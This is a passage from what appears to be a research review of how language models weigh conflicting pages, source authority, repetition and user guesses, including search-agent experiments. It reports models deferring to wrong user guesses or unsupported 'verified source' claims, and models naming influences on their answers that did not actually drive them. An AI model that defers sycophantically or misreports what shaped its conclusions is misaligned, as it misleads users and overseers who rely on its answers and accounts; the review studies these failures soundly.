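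The researchers first gave each model equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, ten times per stock and in random order. They measured the strength of its preference as the difference between its numbers of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. For example, nine buy decisions and one sell decision give a score of 0.8. Average scores by sector ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout but from 0.34 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1.

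The next test used the sector in which each model had the strongest preferences and gave the model more arguments against its preference than for it, such as three against and two for. The flip rate, the share of ten decisions that went against the original preference, was close to 100% for every model when the prompt contained only opposing arguments. It dropped sharply when the prompt included any supporting argument, especially for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3, which had the strongest preferences. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped more often.

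Any fair reader would show part of that drop, since a supporting argument is evidence. But the opposing arguments were always in the majority and all predicted changes of the same size, so a reader who simply added up the arguments would have switched to the opposing view every time.

Lee and colleagues also tested models' preferences for an investment style, such as betting that a falling stock will recover. They kept the number of arguments on each side equal but made the opposing ones stronger. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% change and the supporting ones predicted 5%, most models changed sides less than 60% of the time.

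Lee and colleagues never asked the models for a closed-book answer, so the preferences may not come from the models' memory of the companies. A model that generally answers "buy" would score high on preference and low on flipping without favoring any particular stock. The researchers also warn that the design suits reasoning models poorly because they can calculate the answer from the percentages.

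The final decisions did not show some changes in the models' certainty. When most arguments opposed its preference, DeepSeek V3 became much less certain, as measured by the probabilities it gave to "buy" and "sell", while GPT-4.1, which had weaker preferences, became more certain. A model can therefore take in contrary evidence and still give the same answer, so a reader who sees only the answer won't know how close the decision was.

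### Extended thinking

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models in conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", so none of the models could have a trained belief about the answer. Each conversation began with general rules and then added facts one at a time, some of which created exceptions. After each new fact, the model had to state whether a certain conclusion still followed.

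The researchers measured a model's accuracy just after it had accepted the conclusion. They took its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion and subtracted its accuracy when the next fact undermined it. This gap is 0 if the two accuracies are equal and 1 if the model always repeats "yes". The table gives the gap for problems about rules with exceptions and problems about properties passed down through a hierarchy of categories.

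| Model | Rules with exceptions | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Extended thinking nearly removed the gap in Qwen3-32B, a clean comparison because both runs used the same model. This doesn't show that reasoning removes the bias in general, since GPT-5-mini, the only other configuration with reasoning enabled, still had a gap of 0.67 on rules with exceptions.

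A large gap can also have a simpler cause than a preference for agreeable evidence. A model that fails to apply exceptions, or that tends to repeat its last answer, will get the supporting facts right and the undermining ones wrong. GPT-5-mini's failure came after it had understood the direction of the evidence. When a fact weakened the conclusion, the model recognised this in 95.4% of cases but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20.3%.

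Kawada and Kellis found a similar disconnect when models yielded too easily. On logic problems, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. In both studies, models could comment correctly on the evidence and then give an answer that didn't follow from the comment. So a sentence in a research report acknowledging a weakness in the evidence for overfishing doesn't show that the weakness affected the conclusion.

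### When current models yield and when they hold

Models usually accept a lone page that contradicts their memory, and the main reason seems to be how they interpret the task. Jeripity Venkata gave his five models the same false sentences with two different instructions on 100 of the questions. The models almost always followed the document when told to rely only on it. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. The change in instructions affected the three commercial models' answers far more than any difference in fame did.

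Allowing a model to use its memory has less effect than telling it to prefer its memory. Pham and Tran gave a Qwen model and a Llama model wrong contexts for questions the models could answer correctly unaided, and allowed them to use what they knew. The Qwen model answered correctly in 8.2% of these cases and the Llama model in 12.0%.

Models are less likely to answer from a page when it is implausible, even when instructed to. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage provided. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an alien dance party. A false page about a lake is unlikely to be that absurd, so this resistance offers little protection against ordinary errors.

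There is less evidence from the strongest models on pages that disagree with each other, but it is more reassuring. Igoe and colleagues tested whether supporting and refuting results, shown together, changed a model's stated belief by the sum of their separate effects. If mixed evidence made a model hold on to its existing view, the combined effect would differ from that sum. The difference was a factor of about 1.06 in the odds for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.43 for Claude Opus 5. Both models therefore combined conflicting results fairly consistently, although the test did not sort the hypotheses by how firmly the models already believed them.

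Current models thus accept a single plausible page by default, even when it contradicts a famous fact. They keep their own answer more often when the instructions favour memory, when the page is absurd, or when they have already committed to an answer on a well-known subject. Zhao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that a prior belief or preference influenced models when sources conflicted, but their tests either switched reasoning off or were poorly suited to it. None of these studies varied the strength of a trained belief in a 2026 reasoning model reading conflicting pages.

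## When the dissenting pages are more numerous or more authoritative

In the lake example, four of the five pages give runoff as the cause, and one of those four could come from a national environment agency. Both the majority and the agency's authority should count against a remembered answer of "overfishing" if the pages are independent and the agency has expertise in the subject. When two passages contradicted the model's remembered answer and one supported it, GPT-4 kept its answer on about half of Xie and colleagues' single-fact questions, while most of the other models usually abandoned theirs. Later studies have used larger sets of pages or varied the source to which the pages were attributed.

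### GroupQA

For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (January 2026), Naphade built GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which cover 95 topics and include whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and kept the paragraph of each page that was closest to the question. Two other language models had to agree on which side each page took, and a manual check of 100 pages confirmed 99% of their labels. Questions have an average of 4.5 paragraphs for "yes" and 4.7 for "no". The paragraphs come without a web address, publisher or date, so GroupQA tests the effect of how many pages take each side, but not of how authoritative they are.

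The prior is the probability that a model gives to "yes" before it reads anything, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1. It is a closed-book answer in graded form. The posterior is the same probability after the model has read a set of documents. For a question q with documents D,

prior = P(yes | q) and posterior = P(yes | q, D)

Plasticity is the average size of the change, |posterior − prior|, over all questions. A move from 0.8 to 0.3 contributes 0.5, and so does a move from 0.2 to 0.7.

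### When every page opposes the prior

Naphade gave four models up to ten pages per question, all opposing the model's prior, on a random subset of 200 questions. The pages were distinct in one condition and rewordings of a single page in the other. The flip threshold is the smallest number of pages that changed the answer, averaged over the questions where the answer changed.

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct pages (%) | Flip threshold | Answers flipped by paraphrases (%) | Flip threshold |
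|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 1.52 | 76.5 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 1.44 | 75.6 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 1.27 | 69.8 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 1.34 | 73.7 | 1.95 |

Opposing pages changed most answers, usually with the first or second page. But between 23% and 37% of answers stayed the same after every page, although nothing in the prompt supported them. Some of that resistance may be reasonable. The labelling models rated 88% of the "no" pages as weak evidence, compared with 62% of the "yes" pages. All four models leaned towards "yes" on average before reading, so the opposing pages were often the lower-rated "no" pages. However, Naphade considered the ratings too subjective to use in the experiments.

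The result for paraphrases is harder to defend, because ten rewordings of a page contain no more evidence than the page does. Naphade compares it to the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly. With one or two pages, distinct pages changed more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did. Paraphrases changed more only as the set grew, which also explains their higher thresholds.

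A shortage of distinct pages may explain part of the gap. GroupQA has fewer than five pages per side on average, so many questions would run out of distinct pages well before ten, while GPT-4o could keep producing rewordings. The rewordings were also machine-written, and Tan and colleagues had found that models prefer machine-written passages to search results. But that preference should have helped the rewordings from the first page, and distinct pages were still ahead at that point.

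### Checking the effect of model size

Naphade reports that larger models are more rigid and gives Llama-3.1-70B a plasticity of 0.0074, a tenth of the 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. This is difficult to square with another result. When Llama read all the pages for each question, it changed its answer on 197 of about 1,630 questions, or 12.1%. Even if the other 88% of its probabilities had not moved at all, the average shift on a flipped question could be no larger than

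0.0074 / 0.121 = 0.061

Each flip would then have to be a tiny step across the midpoint, such as from 0.53 to 0.47. That is possible but hard to believe for a model reading nine pages of argument.

The figure is probably a signed average, in which movements towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel. Llama's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688, a difference of 0.007, though the paper elsewhere prints the shift as 0.074. A signed average can be misleading. Gemini's moved only from 0.640 to 0.641, yet Gemini changed 21.5% of its answers, more than any other model. Naphade counted flips from the models' written answers and calculated plasticity from probabilities, so the two need not match exactly, but that alone would not explain so large a gap between them.

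A separate test of ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions gives a better idea of the effect of size. The fitted curve, with size in billions of parameters, is

plasticity = 0.180 × size^(−0.097)

The curve gives about 0.147 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.119 for one with 70 billion, a fall of only a fifth for a model almost nine times larger. It accounts for slightly less than half of the variation between models. Larger models may also know more, in which case their answers should shift less.

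### Adding pages to a mixed set

Naphade also started with one page on each side and then added more. Models needed more of these added pages to change an answer, and they changed far fewer answers. If the first two pages are equally good, they cancel, and a Bayesian reader would need as many further pages as it would without them. Confirmation bias, however, predicts the added resistance.

A model with no memory of the subject could show the same resistance if it followed the proportion of pages. A single opposing page read alone is all of the evidence, but adding one to a balanced pair raises the opposing share only to two thirds. The explanations can be separated by adding the same number of pages that support the prior and comparing the two effects, as the index for Xie and colleagues' data does.

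The mixed set weakened the effect of repetition on Llama-3.1-70B, which was now influenced more by distinct pages than by paraphrases. The smaller models did not improve consistently. Page order had a small effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the agreeing page came first. The models detected conflicts at least 89.8% of the time and assigned pages to the correct side at least 76.2% of the time, so a failure to detect conflicts does not explain their behaviour.

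The models were much worse at identifying what had influenced them. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama which document would change its decision most if it were missing, then removed each document and measured the change. Llama named the right one in 26% of cases. Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model had some information, but not enough for a reader to rely on its account. The test is also severe, because several documents may have almost the same effect and only one can count as correct. Still, a model's statement in a report that the agency's data settled the question is poor evidence that the data did so.

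Instructing the models to reason step by step did not help in this study. Their probabilities moved by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models received the instruction only after they had answered, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

### Comparing authority with number

*AuthorityBench* (2026) defines source authority as how far a publisher deserves trust by default, regardless of what any single document contains. It distinguishes this from credibility, which is a reader's own judgement of trustworthiness.

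Bayes' theorem can be used to compare the effect of a page's authority with the effect of additional pages. In the earlier lake example, each page was right 70% of the time, so it multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the environment agency is right 90% of the time, its page multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is slightly more than the combined effect of two and a half ordinary pages.

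Suppose the agency blames runoff, a blog that is right 60% of the time blames overfishing, and the model starts with its prior of 0.8 for overfishing. The odds for overfishing become

4 × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.67

The probability that the remembered answer is correct is therefore 0.40, so the model should change its answer. If the two sources swap sides, the probability is 0.96. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would be ignoring authority, giving its memory too much weight, or both.

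Early work on conflicting web pages did not examine what happens when the dissenting pages are more numerous or more authoritative. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied questions with one page on each side. According to Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, that study covered the relevance and style of the evidence but not its source.

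### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues tested source preferences in 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They took 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that differed only in that detail. The sources were also fictional and included government offices and newspapers in made-up towns, people with ordinary names, and social media handles such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

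Each model chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with them. The source preference for a pair of tables A and B is

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.55 when the tables have no sources, and 0.70 when A comes from a government office and B from a social media user. The preference for the government office is +0.15, or 15 points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for answer A itself. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because many models favour an answer based on its position.

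The models largely agreed on ranking government first, then newspapers, then individuals, who were either named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with any source to one without, and all favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Eleven models also kept the ranking when they could choose "Can't be answered". Most seldom chose that option, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

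The preferences models state about credibility do not always match their choices. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 results, the stated preference had the same direction as the preference in the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38, both preferences were significant but had opposite directions.

The researchers invented the facts so that no model could remember them. The ranking therefore shows that models can use authority to decide between claims they have no belief about, but not that authority would outweigh a belief. A model could prefer a government page on every fictional question and still choose a blog about the lake because the blog matches the model's training.

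### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against weaker but more numerous social media sources. They compared three ways of strengthening the social media side and measured how far each moved the models' preference from its original value.

| Social media side | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
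| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they kept the government's answer. The models responded strongly to a copy of the same text but hardly at all to a second independent source. Together with the GroupQA result, this suggests that models' apparent preference for the majority answer is largely a response to repeated text.

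An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to imitate the unchanged model, the teacher. The teacher always read the two tables once. The student read them once in some examples and with one table repeated in others. If D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, the training minimised

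0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

The first term preserves the student's other preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if the copy were absent. A short final round of training used only the first term.

The sources in the training data were only newspapers and named people, while the test used government and social media sources. In tests of a government source against an unsourced claim, the method combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The student retained about 72.5% of the preference for government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. In tests of government against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

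The remedy is promising, but the researchers tried it only on one small model and on exact copies of short tables, which software could have deleted. News sites and blogs reword what they copy, and the training did not cover that. The student model also learns the teacher model's ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it.

### Dates, data and descriptions of method

Real pages carry other signs of reliability. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven models of up to 14 billion parameters a series of measurements and a written summary that supported opposite conclusions about a future risk. In one test the more recent source was always right, and in another the more reliable one was. The models followed recency more consistently than stated reliability. They also relied too heavily on forecasts from an external tool, even when the observations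 they were given contradicted the forecast.

The comparison between recency and reliability is not quite even, because recency was marked more clearly. Both sources had explicit timestamps, but Carletti and colleagues marked a series of measurements as unreliable only by blanking out half its values. The remaining values would often still show a clear trend, so a model had some reason to keep using them. All the data were synthetic, and this test also did not involve the model's memory.

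A convincing description of method can outweigh a majority. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources and 1 means it matched the dissenter. A lone dissenter who gave only a number had little effect. When the dissenter also gave a plausible method and valid statistics, the influence ranged from 0.24 for Qwen 32B to 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

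Impossible statistics worked almost as well, with a score of 0.64 for Sonnet. In one case the dissenter reported a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, far narrower than such a sample allows. When the models reviewed this interval on its own, they identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the numbers, but every model that then trusted the false statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. In the lake example, one page with a detailed sampling protocol could therefore outweigh several bare assertions, which is sensible only if the protocol and its figures are sound. The scenarios were invented, so again the models had no remembered answer for the pages to contradict.

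### Authoritative claims against a remembered answer

Several studies from 2026 test authority against a model's memory, but their prompts contain a claim for only one side. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and kept those the models answered correctly. They then added the sentence "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of X. GPT-5.4 switched to the wrong answer on 44.7% of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B on 44.9% and Grok-4.20 on 87.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro switched on only 0.6%, although the researchers could extract a usable answer from only 77% of its replies.

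In the five open-weight models, the same wrong answer changed the fewest responses when it was presented as a hedged suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a "verified source". GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 points when the verified source gave the answer, but fell by 3.1 points when a user claiming to be an expert gave it. Attributing an answer to an authority can therefore override a correct memory in most of these models, even without supporting evidence.

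Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran similar tests on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took hard multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and presented a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Models should rely more on more accurate sources, but this result doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount.

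In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct and addressed questions the model had got wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the suggestions from credible sources and Opus 5 only 27%. Sonnet must therefore have accepted nearly all of the wrong suggestions. Opus rejected almost half of the correct ones, even if it accepted no wrong ones. The two models come from the same company and generation, so deference to authority can't be assumed of current models in general. Shapira and colleagues also found that prompts meant to make a model defer less to users made it defer less to reliable sources.

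Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use a more complete design. They recorded where each of four models stood on 12 health claims, using a seven-point scale, and then presented a counterclaim. They varied its supposed source and supposed evidence over four levels each, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO) and from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the WHO supposedly endorsed a clearly false claim, such as that 5G radiation breaks the bonds in human DNA, the models moved by one or two points on average. They moved less for weaker sources.

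Their main measure makes the effect of authority hard to see because it divides the change in a model's position by the product of the authority and evidence levels. A two-point change counts as 2 for a Reddit user with a pilot study but as 0.125 for the WHO with a large trial. A more direct measure is how often a more authoritative source produced a larger change when the evidence was weak. Averaging the published values over the 12 claims gives 75% for GPT-4o, but only 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. Ties count as failures, which lowers all four figures, but even so, only GPT-4o responded regularly to authority.

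The paper is also inconsistent about whether models ever react by moving further away from the counterclaim. The main text reports no consistent evidence of this, while the appendix describes the effect as strong and growing with authority on some claims. A sign error probably explains the difference. For Grok, the appendix text gives values of −2.00 where its chart shows 2.00. When a model starts out agreeing with a statement, moving towards the counterclaim lowers its score, and the appendix appears to treat such drops as moves away from the counterclaim.

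None of these studies gave the model a page supporting its remembered answer. Qi and Lerman included the model's earlier position and reasoning in the prompt, but as the model's own words rather than as a source. According to the earlier sections, models usually accept the answer on a lone dissenting page and favor memory mainly when some page agrees with it. High rates of deference to a single authoritative claim are therefore weak evidence of how a model would choose between an agency page and a blog that agrees with its memory.

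### The experiment that crosses memory with authority

No known study measures a model's belief, then gives it one page that supports the belief and one that contradicts it, and varies which page has the more authoritative source. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a similar prompt, in which "widely repeated claims" are followed by misleading statements from "verified records". But only the misleading statements get the stronger label, so the prompt can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) crosses the presence of citations with the truth of a claim in more than 220,000 prompts. But a model can disbelieve a true claim, so truth can't be used as a measure of belief. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the choice of source in such conflicts as an unresolved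 question.

The basic experiment would be simple. Researchers would collect closed-book answers, have one writer produce a page for each side, and label one page as the agency's and the other as an anonymous blog's. They would then swap the labels and leave the text alone. If M is the percentage of definite answers that match memory, the index from the two-against-one tests carries over:

M(agency agrees with memory) + M(agency disagrees) − 100

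If a model gives its remembered answer 95% of the time when the agency supports it and 60% of the time when the agency opposes it, the 35-point difference is the effect of authority. The index of 55 shows that a strong preference for the remembered answer remains after the labels are swapped. As before, models with opposite beliefs should be given the same pages, to rule out differences between the pages as the cause.

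The survey also proposes asking the same question with true updates and with plausible false ones, and reporting how often the model switches when it should and when it shouldn't. This index doesn't cover that. A model that always sided with the agency would score 0 on the index but would still repeat every error on a page forged in the agency's name.

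## How search agents find, open and use opposing pages

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose every page the model read. A search agent chooses its own pages. Its searches may never return the runoff pages, it may leave them unopened, or it may open them and still answer "overfishing". All three failures end in the same wrong answer and can be told apart only from a log of the agent's steps.

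### Invented worlds with a planted guess

Xiao and Yu logged these steps for ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words. They used 200 of the worlds to test the effect of a hypothesis. Each of these had three documents supporting the correct answer to a question and three supporting a wrong one. For example, records from the time listed Dagny Vantiel as the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, while later records wrongly listed Maren Corvane. An agent could make eight tool calls. Each call either ran a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with nine-word snippets, or opened a document in full.

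The table compares the plain question with a condition in which the user guessed the wrong name and asked the agent to check it. An "opposing" document supports the correct answer and so contradicts the guess. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the plain question and the second for the wrong guess.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Surfaced an opposing document (%) | Opened one (%) | Gave the wrong answer after opening one (%) |
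|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0, 20.5 | 75.5, 20.5 | 19, 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5, 34.5 | 75.5, 33.0 | 1, 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5, 66.0 | 58.0, 25.5 | 2, 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5, 75.0 | 74.5, 67.5 | 23, 45 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5, 75.3 | 75.5, 73.7 | 1, 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3, 75.4 | 75.3, 74.4 | 5, 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5, 75.5 | 73.5, 75.0 | 0, 0 |
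| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5, 80.5 | 76.5, 78.0 | 1, 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0, 79.0 | 76.5, 77.0 | 0, 0 |

The small gains for the last three models could easily be due to chance. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty replies for a fair comparison.

Luna and Sol lost the most accuracy because opposing documents largely disappeared from their search results. When one did appear, they nearly always opened it, and Sol never gave the wrong answer afterwards. The documents disappeared because both models searched for the guessed name much more often. Luna included it in 14% of its queries for the plain question and in 79% after the wrong guess. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" ranks documents containing her name higher, so the three documents that support her as the answer can fill all three places in the results.

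Xiao and Yu say they can't tell whether these agents preferred supporting evidence or simply repeated the user's words. Searching for the guessed name is a natural way to check a guess, like testing 8-10-12 in Wason's puzzle. Here it was a poor check because the documents that could refute the guess named someone else, while those that mentioned Corvane supported her. An agent asked to check whether overfishing emptied a lake could have the same problem if it put "overfishing" in every query.

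Qwen3-Next's searches still returned opposing documents in most worlds, but it opened them less than half as often. GLM-5, Haiku and MiniMax opened them nearly as often as before and then gave the wrong answer more often. MiniMax already gave the wrong answer in 23% of such runs when the user offered no guess, so some of its errors came from using evidence poorly in general.

Deferring to a user's guess can also help. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the guess was correct and fell by 43.5 points when it was wrong, so guesses would improve its accuracy overall if users were right more than 43.5 / (43.5 + 30.5), or 59%, of the time.

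The experiment shows that a user's hypothesis can narrow a search, and that some current models resist this. It uses fictional worlds, which exclude beliefs from training, so it can't show whether a remembered answer would have the same effect.

### The model's own guess and the first result

Xiao and Yu also had the models state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, GLM-5's, was a clear effect. The result offers limited reassurance, because a model guessing the author of a fictional book will seldom pick the name given in the misleading documents, so its search will find nothing to support the guess. If a model instead has a trained belief about a real lake, the web probably contains pages that agree with it.

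Models' own guesses had more influence in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, where a model's guess usually fits the examples it has already seen. All eleven model configurations they tested proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it, by about seven to one for Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on. Configurations that proposed more contradicting triples tended to find the hidden rule more often.

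One-sided reading can also begin without a hypothesis. In a separate set of worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of search results to show one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They then swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Putting the wrong-answer document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points for GLM-5, 26.0 for Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. The result for the tenth, Fable 5, was uncertain because some replies were missing.

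Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are also on this list, although a wrong guess from the user had not hurt their performance. When the wrong document came first, Opus opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened a document supporting the right answer in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

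The agents had only three tool calls. An agent that searched once and opened two documents would have found one supporting each name and had little reason to prefer either. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs, which is a sensible response to a tie and explains why order had little effect on it. When the researchers put all five relevant documents in the prompt in full, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. But three of those five documents supported the right answer, so there was no tie, and the comparison doesn't show that searching by itself makes models sensitive to order.

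### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two added instructions on six of the models, both meant to counter the wrong guess. One told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from runs with the same wrong guess but no added instruction.

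| Model | Seek counter-evidence: opened | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

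Telling Sol to seek counter-evidence recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy. Telling Sol and Luna to read both sides helped about half as much, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate answer can follow that instruction by opening one page. GLM-5 was already opening the right documents. Its accuracy rose by 30.1 points with almost no change in which ones it opened, so the instruction must have changed how it used them.

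MiniMax opened more opposing documents and became less accurate. One possible reason is that the instruction refers to the agent's current hypothesis, not the user's. If MiniMax had already switched to the right answer, it would have searched for evidence against that answer, and every world contained three documents with such evidence. The number of opposing pages an agent opens is therefore a poor measure of whether a remedy works.

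Similar instructions had more consistent effects in the number game, but only for some models. Jhaveri and colleagues told models either to test a triple opposite to the last one in some respect or to track two complementary rules at once. Across the six configurations that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Across the five that did not, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second. Looking for contrary evidence is also safer in the game than on the web, because the game's feedback is always true, while an agent that searches the web for evidence against a correct answer may find a page that is wrong.

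### A model's own wrong answer on real questions

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, replaced the fictional worlds with BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked which documents contain each answer. The researchers first collected a wrong closed-book answer from each model, then ran the model as a search agent on 100 of the questions, with and without a reminder that this answer had been its best guess.

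Reminding the models of their wrong closed-book answer raised the share of runs that ended on it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the remembered answer had little influence until it appeared in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that models are much more likely to keep an answer when it is visible to them.

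These were probably weak beliefs, though. The researchers used the first wrong answer a model gave in five closed-book attempts, and if it gave none, they took one from a similar question. Few of these answers would pass Xie and colleagues' stability check. The effect also shrank in a second set of runs with different settings. With the reminder, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer in 2 of 25 of these runs and Nemotron in none.

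Unlike the user's guess in the tests of Luna and Sol, the reminder did not push correct pages out of the search results. Qwen3.5 retrieved 50.4% of the answer pages without the reminder and 51.4% with it, even though its queries mentioned the wrong answer 9 percentage points more often with the reminder. The search tool in this study matched meaning instead of exact words, which may have made those queries less damaging. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

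Pagadala and colleagues also placed an answer page at the top of the first search results, for 25 questions with Qwen3.5 and 26 with Nemotron. The agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, and the reminder made no consistent difference. These agents therefore often leave useful pages unopened, whether or not the pages contradict them. Unopened runoff pages in a log are not enough to show bias without a comparison with unopened overfishing pages.

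Accuracy rose by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron when the agent's instructions included the decisive passage instead of an uninformative one. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its tool calls searching in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer. In a further test without search, the researchers gave four models passages that contained the answer, along with a wrong answer presented as a confident earlier reply. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and the other three models lost at most two points.

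### LiveBrowseComp and queries that come from the model

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines what agents do when their training covers part of the answer. One test traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. In every model tested, that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page, for more than half of the queries. The share grew as the search went on and passed 60% in later rounds.

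That reasoning includes deductions from the clues in the question and combinations of facts the agent has already found, as well as memory. A query that starts from a guess is also not necessarily biased, since it may still turn up evidence against the guess. The figure shows what directs the search, but not whether the agent ignores what it finds.

In a second measurement, agents used evidence for the answer in 24.7% to 32.2% of the cases where a search returned it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds. This resembles the observation neglect that Yu and colleagues describe in research reports, but an agent has no need to repeat a fact when the same page comes up again.

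Search agents often retrieve the same relevant documents again. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that 20% to 29% of searches returned only relevant documents that the agent had already retrieved, while 6% to 23% returned new ones. If *LiveBrowseComp* counted each repeat as a new chance to use the evidence, its rate of evidence use could fall below one third even if agents ignored little of the evidence.

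### Search with the supporting evidence removed
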